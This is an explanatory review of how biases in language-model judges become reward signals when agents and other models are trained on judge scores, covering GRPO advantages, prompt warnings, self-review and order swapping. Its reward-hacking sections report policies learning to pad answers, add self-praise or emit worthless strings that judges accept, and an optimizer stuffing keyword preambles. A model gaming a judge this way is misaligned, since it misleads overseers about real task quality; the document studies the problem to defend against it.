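# Debiasing language-model judges that supply rewards for agent training

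## How a judge's bias becomes a training signal

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the work of another model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents such judges as a compromise between expert graders, who weigh context but are expensive and can be inconsistent, and automatic metrics, which are cheap but mostly count overlapping words. Many developers now also use a judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Judges are useful here because many tasks have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a test suite, but it cannot easily tell whether a travel plan suits a group of four people.

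Language-model judges make systematic errors, or biases. Many favour the answer they read first, or the longer one. On a leaderboard, such a bias only misranks some models, but in training, the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. Debiasing means trying to remove these biases from the judge, or at least keep them out of the reward.

The model being trained is called the policy. On each task, it produces an answer or, if it works as an agent, a trajectory, which is the full record of its actions and observations in one attempt. The judge reads the answer or trajectory and scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

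Training agents on a judge's reward can work well. In *SeekJudge* (2026), agents that learned to operate a desktop computer this way had a success rate on test tasks that was on average 3.3 percentage points higher than that of agents trained on the environment's own rule-based checks. The task sets were small, with 12 to 24 tasks per domain, but results like this explain why researchers try to repair judges instead of giving them up.

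### Scores, comparisons and steps

A pointwise judge scores one attempt at a time, with either a number or a yes or no. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a typical one. Its policy learns to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent, and the judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The reward combines the judge's scores with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one. The check is there to guard against a policy that learns to exploit the judge.

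A pairwise judge looks at two attempts and names the better one. The training code then has to turn these verdicts into numbers, for example by calculating the share of comparisons that each attempt wins. A judge can instead score each attempt directly, but Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, note that a judge with no reference answer struggles to give an objective score and is easily swayed by context. Comparisons avoid part of that problem, and Gu and colleagues report that they bring models closer to human graders. But the prompt has to present one option before the other, which makes position bias possible, a judge's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears.

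Judges also differ in whether they grade the result of an attempt (outcome judges) or the steps that led to it (process judges). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the two by timing. An outcome reward is zero until the end of the attempt, while a step-level reward arrives at the end of each step and so gives the policy more information about where it went wrong. In *Counsel* (2026), a strict process judge for agents grades each step using only the information the agent had at that moment. The choice of judge matters more for agents than for chat, because an agent can take a bad step and still deliver a faultless final reply. *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines whether off-the-shelf judges can detect such steps.

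A judge can also influence output without any training. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. The model's weights don't change, so the judge's errors affect only which answer the system returns.

Training can move a policy much further from where it began, so many recipes include a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the policy as it stood before training. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence. The penalty limits how far the policy can pursue any reward, including a mistaken one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used it with a weight of 0.04. Newer recipes often omit it. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains agents to solve mathematics problems with tools, drops it to encourage exploration. A correction to the judge may therefore have to work without this penalty.

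### Biases with human parallels

Ye and colleagues catalogued twelve judge biases. They tested for them by changing the material to be graded in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as adding an invented book citation, and checking whether the verdict changed. Several of the twelve resemble habits that psychologists have long described in people.

| Pattern | In a language-model judge | In people |
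|---|---|---|
| Order | Swapping two answers changes the verdict | The order of presentation sways tasters and contest juries |
| Length | A longer answer wins although it is less clear or accurate | Longer essays tend to get higher marks |
| Polish | A fluent account of a failed attempt earns credit | Fluent speakers come across as more competent |
| Authority | A made-up citation raises an answer's standing | People defer to titles and credentials |
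| Majority | A line saying that 90% prefer one answer sways the verdict | Solomon Asch's subjects misjudged the length of lines after hearing others do so |
| Anchoring | An earlier draft in the prompt shifts the score of the revision | An arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards it |
| Outcome | Knowledge that an attempt succeeded raises the grade of its steps | People rate the same medical decision higher when the patient did well |

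The anchoring row is the loosest fit, because Ye and colleagues have no entry by that name. The closest is what they call refinement-aware bias. In their example, a revised answer gets 7 points alone and 8 points beside the draft it replaced. Polish matters more than its place in the list suggests. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that, for agents, rewarding polish is the error that decides whether a judge is safe to use, since an agent that failed can still describe its failure as a success.

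A teacher may take a long essay as a sign of effort, but a language model that prefers long answers may do so for a different reason. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) padded good answers with repeated sentences and asked a small open model to choose between the original and padded versions. The model chose the padded version in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%), although the same code did the padding in both languages. KC suggests that the model may have seen less Hindi in training, which has little to do with why teachers like long essays. Because the sample is so small, the size of the gap is uncertain.

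Other errors have no human parallel. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a judge of mathematics answers that accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of problems. Remedies that help people, such as a warning or a second opinion, therefore need their own tests on language-model judges, and a list of human-like biases will not cover every error a policy might find.

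### What the group average cancels and what it keeps

How much harm a bias does depends on how the training algorithm uses the score. Group-relative methods, which Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, call the default for this kind of training, never use a score on its own. The best known is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. It has the policy make several attempts at the same task, called a rollout group, and measures each attempt against the others. The result is the attempt's advantage:

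$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. Some variants skip the division by the standard deviation, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues gives questions uneven weight according to their difficulty. The division never changes an advantage's sign, so an example needs only the subtraction.

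Suppose four attempts have true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the judge reports them exactly. The mean is 0.5 and the centred advantages are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. If a lenient judge adds 0.1 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Now suppose the worst attempt is very long, and the judge adds 0.5 to that attempt alone.

| True quality | Advantage with a fair judge | Score with a length bonus | Advantage with a length bonus |
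|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (long) | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.075 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.225 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | −0.025 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 | +0.175 |

The mean has risen to 0.625. Training now slightly reinforces the attempt it should have discouraged most. The higher mean also makes the second-best attempt's advantage negative, although its score has not changed. Best-of-four selection would have been unaffected, because the best attempt still has the highest score. So a judge can score the best attempt highest and still train the policy in the wrong direction on the rest of the group.

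A bias that moves every score in the group by the same amount cancels out. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that a reward shared by the whole group contributes nothing to the expected GRPO update. But the scale must leave room for every score to shift equally. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge whose scores were so close to the ceiling that they were almost constant within every group the researchers inspected. With such a judge, the differences between good and bad attempts largely disappear along with the bias.

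A bias unrelated to the content of the attempts adds noise. Position bias is of this kind when the software assigns the two slots at random, since nothing the policy writes can get it the better slot. Noise still slows learning, and Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work out by how much. Assume that the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. For an attempt whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the group's mean, GRPO gives the advantage the correct sign with probability

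$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where SNR is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, errors as large as the true differences leave the sign right about 86% of the time. Errors twice as large bring that down to 70%. Averaging M independent calls to the judge divides the variance by M, so enough calls will remove the noise. They will not remove a bias that every call has in common.

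A policy learns a judge's bias when the bias is tied to something the policy can change. Length is the clearest example. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for training on open-ended questions, tried different judges. One rewarded longer responses, and the policy trained on it reached the maximum length more often.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a judge's error is noise or a bias that the policy can learn. Zheng and colleagues changed only the order in which a travel plan discussed its travellers, and the score from a fully deterministic judge rose from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. This effect acts as noise as long as the policy orders travellers haphazardly. But the policy writes the plan, so if one order reliably scores higher, training can teach the policy to use it.

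Dividing by the standard deviation makes small biases count for more when the attempts are otherwise equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that in a group of eight, if seven rewards are the same and the eighth is higher by any amount, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, just as if it alone had solved the task. *EFRame* (2025) points out that this matters when all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, because a side signal such as length then decides which ones training reinforces.

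### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. In these terms, hacking means that the average bias term grows while average true quality stays the same or falls.

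Nobody can observe the separate terms in ordinary training, so the researchers built a judge with a known bias. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on either instruction following or health questions. Each run added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected one chosen feature, which was certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or declined. On health questions, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on a standard test, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

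Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, so ordinary learning and the bonus both encouraged it at first. In the two combinations without hacking, the researchers suspect that the policy almost never produced the feature, and training can only reinforce what the policy tries.

Lyu and colleagues predicted which worthless strings a policy would learn from a string's exposure, which is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a string that makes up 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times a step. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, against seven judges. A worthless string took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs, and the first to take hold was always the one with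 the highest exposure. That string was also the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6 of the 12 runs. All the cases came from hard problems, where an accepted worthless string is often the only rewarded answer in its group and so gets a large advantage.

The unmodified model produced such strings in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data. The result is therefore better evidence of which flaw training exploits first than of how often such flaws cause trouble in practice.

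### Why a static benchmark may mislead

The easiest way to check a correction is with a static benchmark, a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels on which no policy is training. The researcher runs the judge over the set and counts how often it agrees with the labels. But training shifts the outputs the judge has to grade toward whatever scores well. In effect, it searches for the judge's errors, including errors so rare in the fixed set that they hardly affected the count. Pan and colleagues describe the same problem for learned reward models, which have to extrapolate as the policy moves away from their training data. *DeepSeekMath* addresses it with a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs.

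In Lyu and colleagues' runs, one judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, however, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original judge in one of three. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar result in general chat and reasoning. Two judges scored about the same on standard benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed.

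A judge can also fail without anyone exploiting it. In *Small Language Models as Judges*, the judge that gave nearly constant scores was highly accurate on fixed data, but a smaller judge that spread its scores more widely produced the better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives a whole group the same reward, separately from how often it is right.

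Even when no agent is trained on its scores, a judge that agrees with human labels on one set of examples may not agree with them on the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that adjusted a judge on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same judge matched them 51.9% of the time. An automatic prompt optimizer in the same project found keywords that raised the judge's scores and began every answer with a preamble full of them.

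Static benchmarks are still useful. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 human-labeled attempts by phone-operating agents, then trained agents on rewards from several judges. The more accurate the judge, the better the agent trained on its rewards. Benchmark accuracy seems informative when the judges differ a good deal and the policy does not find a loophole, but neither condition can be checked from the benchmark alone.

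### Five families of correction

Prompt-based debiasing changes the judge's instructions, for instance by warning it about a bias. Position swapping asks the judge about the same pair in both orders and combines the answers. A judge ensemble, or jury, pools the scores or votes of several judges in the hope that their errors differ. Calibration uses trusted labels, often from people, to adjust a judge until its scores match those labels or true probabilities. Hiding outcomes means not telling a process judge whether the attempt succeeded, so that it has to grade each step on what the agent knew at the time.

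## Warning the judge about its biases: nine strategies compared on fixed benchmarks

Changing the judge's instructions takes the fewest resources of these corrections, because it needs no labels and often no extra model calls. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of running a judge, including an uncorrected baseline. The five judges were the April to June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. In every test, a judge compared two written answers. Soumik did not train a policy, and none of the answers came from agents.

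### What the strategies ask of the judge

The baseline prompt asks for a verdict (A, B or tie) and a reason. Like the baseline, two of the corrections need only one call. In the first, the judge uses a rubric to score both answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and the higher total wins. Soumik calls this rubric calibrated, although it uses no trusted labels. In the second, chain-of-thought prompting, the judge writes out an analysis before giving its verdict.

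Position swapping calls the judge twice, once with each answer order, and returns a tie if the verdicts disagree. A same-family ensemble asks one model three times, with different amounts of randomness, and takes the majority verdict. The combined strategy puts the rubric and the step-by-step instructions in one prompt and runs it in both orders. Soumik also ran an ensemble of judges from different families, a judge guided by a reference answer and a larger combination. The main comparison covers only swapping, the rubric, step-by-step reasoning and the combined strategy.

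None of the instructions Soumik describes names a bias. They test whether a judge that works more carefully is also less biased. Soumik recommends telling judges to ignore formatting, but did not test that advice.

### How biased the judges were

Soumik built 375 pairs of answers to measure each bias separately. Each style pair presents the same content in markdown, with headings and bullet points, and in plain prose. Each length pair contains a short answer and a padded version with no new facts. Each position pair contains two identical answers. Most of the remaining pairs test whether a judge favours answers from its own model family.

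The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the markdown answer (or the longer one, for length bias) minus the share in which it picks the other answer. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always picks the markdown or longer answer.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Length bias, step-by-step | Length bias, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
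| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

Style bias was larger than length or position bias for every judge except Llama. The judges might have preferred markdown because it was easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap between the humans and the Gemini models is too wide for this imprecision to matter much.

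Three judges favored padded answers, Claude slightly favored the shorter answer, and GPT-4o showed almost no length bias. Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge.

That last figure may understate position bias. In an earlier version of the study, markdown always came first, and all five judges had a style bias of at least 0.76. Soumik then added a copy of each pair in the opposite order, and GPT-4o's average style bias fell to 0.10. If its verdicts on the original pairs did not change, GPT-4o must have leaned towards prose when prose came first, which means it favoured the first slot. A judge can call two identical answers a tie, so a test with identical answers may miss a position bias that appears when the answers differ.

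The earlier version also assumed that the first answer in each length pair was the longer one, which was wrong for 16 of the 50 pairs. It concluded that all five judges preferred shorter answers. When Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, the result reversed for three of the judges.

### Where agreement rose and where swapping did harm

Soumik then checked the judges against labels on two benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 400 pairs of chat answers with human preferences. LLMBar supplied 200 pairs in which one answer clearly follows the instruction better and the other has some superficial appeal. The table gives the change in agreement from the baseline in percentage points, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar.

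| Judge | Position swapping | Rubric | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5* | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5* / +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.3* / +13.0* | +11.5* / +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 / −6.5* | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0* |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1* | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |

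The asterisks mark changes that remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Each benchmark involves 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance even if no strategy worked. Soumik used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

Three gains on MT-Bench pass the first test: Claude's with step-by-step reasoning, and Claude's and Flash's with the combined strategy. A second test, which counts only the pairs on which the baseline and the strategy differ in correctness, confirms the two combined gains but not Claude's gain from reasoning alone. With 400 pairs, the tests would probably miss gains smaller than 4 or 5 points. Such small effects also differed between versions. In the earlier version, swapping raised Gemini Pro's agreement by 4.6 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 2.4, while in the revision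 it raised both slightly.

With the combined strategy, Flash reached 71.0% agreement, the highest in the study. Soumik puts its cost at about a fifteenth of Claude's with the same strategy. A cheaper judge with better instructions can therefore match a more expensive one on this kind of data, which matters when training requires millions of verdicts.

Swapping does harm on LLMBar because differing verdicts from the two orders count as a tie, which is always wrong there since one answer is always better. On MT-Bench, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties. Flash called only 17 ties at baseline and 65 with the combined strategy, so part of its gain may come from matching human ties more often. Claude's gain from reasoning needs another explanation, because its ties fell from 98 to 14.

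These ties would have a different effect in training, where both attempts would get the same credit for the comparison. The policy would learn less than it would from a correct verdict, but it would not learn to prefer the worse attempt.

### Agreement can rise while a bias grows

The combined strategy gave Claude its largest gain in agreement, but it also moved Claude's length bias from −0.12 to +0.14 and its style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. Flash agreed with people more often, but its preference for padding grew from 0.24 to 0.36. With only 50 length pairs, a change of this size could be partly chance, but four of the five judges moved towards longer answers. Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No strategy reduced length bias across all the judges.

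A judge's agreement score can rise while its bias gets worse, because agreement is an average over whatever pairs the benchmark contains. Suppose that length is misleading in 10 of every 100 pairs. A judge gets 60% of the ordinary pairs right and 40% of the misleading ones, which makes 58% overall. A new prompt raises its accuracy on ordinary pairs to 75% and lowers its accuracy on misleading pairs to 30%. Overall agreement rises to 70.5%, although padding now misleads the judge more often.

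Training can then undo the gain. As the policy learns to pad its answers, misleading pairs become more common. When they make up 60% of comparisons, the judge is right 48% of the time with either prompt, and above 60% it does worse with the new prompt than with the old one.

Human labels can hide the problem too. If the people who labelled the data also liked long answers, a judge that comes to share their taste will agree with them more. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner measure. It counts a verdict as biased only if the judge was right about the original pair and wrong after the misleading feature was added, which separates bias from ordinary mistakes.

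### Naming the bias and asking for a second look

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B as judges. The standard prompt already tells the judge to be objective and avoid any bias. The warning added to it names one bias, describes it and explains what to ignore. For authority bias, the warning tells the judge that invented citations do not make a claim true and that a casual or hesitant answer may still be correct.

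The other method, self-review, begins after the judge has made its choice. The same model receives that choice and a description of the bias, reasons about whether the bias affected the choice, and answers yes or no. It then chooses again with this analysis as input.

Yin and colleagues ran both methods on 500 examples for each of seven biases. They measured position bias by consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. They measured the other six by accuracy on examples where the misleading feature favours a wrong answer. In the bandwagon examples, a made-up majority prefers the wrong answer, and in the sentiment examples, the wrong answers sound cheerful while the right one sounds gloomy. The table shows the change from the standard prompt in percentage points.

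| Bias | Warning: Claude | Warning: gpt-oss | Warning: Gemma | Self-review: Claude | Self-review: gpt-oss | Self-review: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +4.6 | +0.8 | +15.2 |
| Position | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 | +4.4 | −1.8 | +4.1 |
| Bandwagon | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 | +4.4 | +6.0 |
| Sentiment | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| Authority | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 | +5.6 | +11.2 | +14.6 |
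| Confidence | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.4 |

The warning raised 13 of the 21 scores, lowered seven and left one unchanged, while self-review raised 20. Every loss was under two points, or at most nine of 500 examples, so some may be due to chance. Even so, the formatting warning did not help any of the three judges.

The warning beat self-review for every judge only on authority bias. Claude got 106 of the authority examples wrong with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-review corrected 28. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. In its review, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent, but concluded that the answer citing it addressed the question more directly and that its choice was therefore unbiased. The review prompt may have encouraged this, since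 it instructs the model to answer "no" in ambiguous cases.

The pattern reverses for length bias. The examples are mathematics problems in which the correct option gives only the final answer, while the wrong one shows its working and averages roughly 100 words. Telling a judge that length doesn't matter helps little if it can't tell which answer is right. During self-review, the judge writes out its reasoning, which may give it a chance to solve the problem.

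Extra reasoning does not account for the whole gain, at least for Claude. Accuracy on the length examples rose by 4.6 points when the review prompt mentioned length, but by only 0.8 points when it included only the general phrase "any systematic bias". On position and sentiment, the general prompt worked as well as the specific one. Yin and colleagues did not repeat this check on Gemma, where self-review helped most.

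### An earlier score that the warning could not cancel

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found a bias that persisted despite both a warning and step-by-step reasoning. They asked eight judges to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also contained a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the note was present. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

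The researchers then tried two remedies, but only with GPT-4.1 grading a summary. They instructed the judge either to analyse each criterion separately before scoring or to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Instruction | Score without the note | Score with the note | Shift | Change in score per point of the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
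| Step-by-step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the shift larger. The warning left the average shift about the same, but GPT-4.1's score no longer rose or fell with the earlier number. It still dropped by almost half a point whenever the note was present.

This partial success could help group-relative training. If every attempt in a rollout group carries a note with a different earlier score, the shared drop cancels out, whereas a judge that follows the numbers would distort the ranking. If only some attempts carry a note, those attempts lose almost half a point. But one summary cannot show whether the drop would be the same for every attempt.

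The same warning did better on a classification task. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a compliance system into three categories, and the researchers attached a wrong earlier label to 219 messages that an older classifier had got right. With the standard prompt, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 68.0% without the wrong label, about eight points lower than with the standard prompt, and 62.6% with it. Step-by-step reasoning did help on another 222 messages, which the older classifier had got wrong.

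Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that developers should test a remedy on the model and task they plan to use. They also recommend leaving out irrelevant earlier scores wherever possible, since a judge can't anchor on scores it isn't shown.

### Why a warning may help, do nothing or overcorrect

Yin and colleagues suggest that large models already have knowledge of these biases but use it only when prompted. Authority bias fits this account well, because the citation is a visible part of the answer and a judge can set it aside when weighing the claim.

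A warning may have no effect when the judge cannot detect how the feature affects its scores, or when the underlying problem is a lack of knowledge. GPT-4.1 could stop following the earlier score and still mark down a text for being a revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that anchoring similarly persists in people even when they know about it.

The judge's ability may also matter. Yang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, to avoid specific biases. Its scores rose by 1.4 points for length, 2.4 for position and 0.8 for bandwagon, and fell by 0.5 for sentiment. A separate model, trained to detect biased verdicts and explain the problem to the judge, worked better. But some judges, including GPT-4o, often kept their original answer after the detector flagged it. When Yin and colleagues tried the same detector on their newer judges, it made all three less consistent on position,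 a bias it had been trained to recognize, with Gemma's consistency falling from 83.7% to 60.4%.

Overcorrection is harder to see in these results because, except for position, every test of a warning used examples in which the wrong answer had the suspicious feature. A judge that always chose the shorter, plainer or more hesitant answer would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues found this problem in a version of their detector trained on labels without written reasoning. It did well on the ordinary test set, but its accuracy fell to zero on a new set in which the longer answer was always right.

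Soumik checks for this with 25 pairs in which a complete answer competes with a version cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer is better. With the step-by-step or combined prompt, the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. But those prompts do not mention length, and Yin and colleagues did not run such a check on their warnings. The omission matters for training because an overcorrected judge is still biased, and the policy might learn to leave out things the reader needs instead of padding its answers.

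### Training on a warned judge

No published experiment appears to have compared policies trained on the same judge with and without a bias warning, so whether the gains from such warnings survive training is untested. Developers sometimes add rules against known exploits to a judge's prompt while a policy trains, but those rules describe the policy's behavior rather than the judge's biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses GRPO on pairs with added biases, but it trains the judge rather than a policy.

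*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* provides some evidence on how a judge's step-by-step reasoning affects training. Small policies were trained with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, wrote one after it or gave the verdict alone. Across 16 combinations of policy, judge and test set, writing the critique first produced the best policy in three, counting one tie, while writing it last did so in 12. In one case with a weak judge, the policy scored 0.302 on held-out science questions when the critique came first, 0.340 without a critique and 0.346 when the critique came last. The researchers suspect that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it.

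That could explain why reasoning first does harm, but not why explaining afterwards would help. A language model writes its output in order, so a critique written after the verdict cannot change the verdict. Any advantage over asking for the verdict alone must come from the prompt's different wording or from chance, and many differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* changed only the prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned small judges of 1.7 billion parameters either to reason before grading or to grade directly, then trained policies on their rewards. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their own judge. When a much larger model graded the same policies, the scores of those trained on direct judges had collapsed. The policies trained on reasoning judges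 peaked higher and declined less, but they still got worse as training continued.

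## Asking about each pair in both orders: the Swap-Pair image reward

Position swapping means asking the judge about each pair in both orders, so unlike a warning, it doesn't rely on the judge to correct itself. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on training in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, keeping the policy and the judge fixed and changing only how they questioned the judge.

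The policy is an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the main judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images. The generator turns a prompt into one picture without a trajectory of actions, so these results are not direct evidence about agents that work over many steps. But training uses GRPO with groups of eight, so the judge's errors carry into the advantages in the same way as they would for an agent.

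### What the two orders cancel

When the judge compares two images, it gives each a probability of being better. The arithmetic is easier if each probability p is converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and positive log-odds for image x mean that the judge favours x.

Suppose that the log-odds for x over y would be d if order had no effect, and that coming first adds a bonus b. When x comes first, the judge reports d + b. When y comes first, the bonus goes to y, and the log-odds for x are d − b. Adding the two gives

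$$(d + b) + (d - b) = 2d$$

and the bonus is gone. Take d = −0.3, a slight preference for y, and b = 0.8. With x first, the log-odds for x are 0.5, or a probability of 62%, and the judge picks x. With y first, they are −1.1, or 25%, and it picks y. The sum is −0.6, so the combined verdict is y, which matches the judge's underlying preference.

Counting votes instead of adding log-odds would give a tie here, because each image wins once. The two votes agree only when the underlying preference is stronger than the bonus, so vote counting can't rank close pairs. Such ties can be common. When Chang and colleagues paired the three images that people ranked highest for each prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B chose whichever image came first in both orders for 45% of the pairs. Ties are also why swapping lowered agreement on LLMBar in Soumik's tests. Adding log-odds avoids most ties, but it needs the judge's probabilities,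 and some commercial models return only text.

The cancellation fails if the bonus for coming first depends on the content. Suppose the bonus is 0.8 for x but only 0.1 for y, perhaps because x is a striking image that affects how the judge sees the next one. The sum is (−0.3 + 0.8) + (−0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1, so the combined verdict wrongly favours x. Repeating the procedure would give the same verdict, so a consistency check would not reveal the error. A policy could also learn to exploit this bias, since the leftover bonus depends on the type of image and not on its position.

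Other biases are part of d, and swapping leaves them untouched. A judge that overrates bright colours will overrate them in both orders.

Chang and colleagues tested the Swap-Pair reward on 729 pairs from MJ-Bench, a benchmark that records which of two images human annotators preferred. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the preferred image 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. Asking once in a random order would give 65.8% accuracy, and combining both orders raised this to 70.1%. Three of the other four judges gained between 2.3 and 5.7 points. The fifth, which had the smallest order effect, did not gain. Even after the correction, the judges disagreed with the annotators on about 30% of pairs or more, for reasons that swapping cannot correct.

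### From pair verdicts to a reward

Chang and colleagues propose Swap-Pair, in which the judge compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight images in both orders, for a total of 56 calls. One image beats another if the log-odds, summed over the two orders, favour it. Each image's reward is the share of its seven opponents that it beats, with a tie counting as half a win. The size of each sum does not affect the reward.

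The closest control asks the judge about each pair once, with the lower-numbered image first, and also uses each image's share of wins as its reward. A second control, an older method called pairwise ranking prompting, uses the same 56 calls as Swap-Pair but counts votes. The remaining controls either have the judge rate each image alone from 1 to 10 or show it all eight images in one prompt, which is known as listwise judging. One version of listwise judging uses a single call, and the other averages eight calls that rotate the images through the slots.

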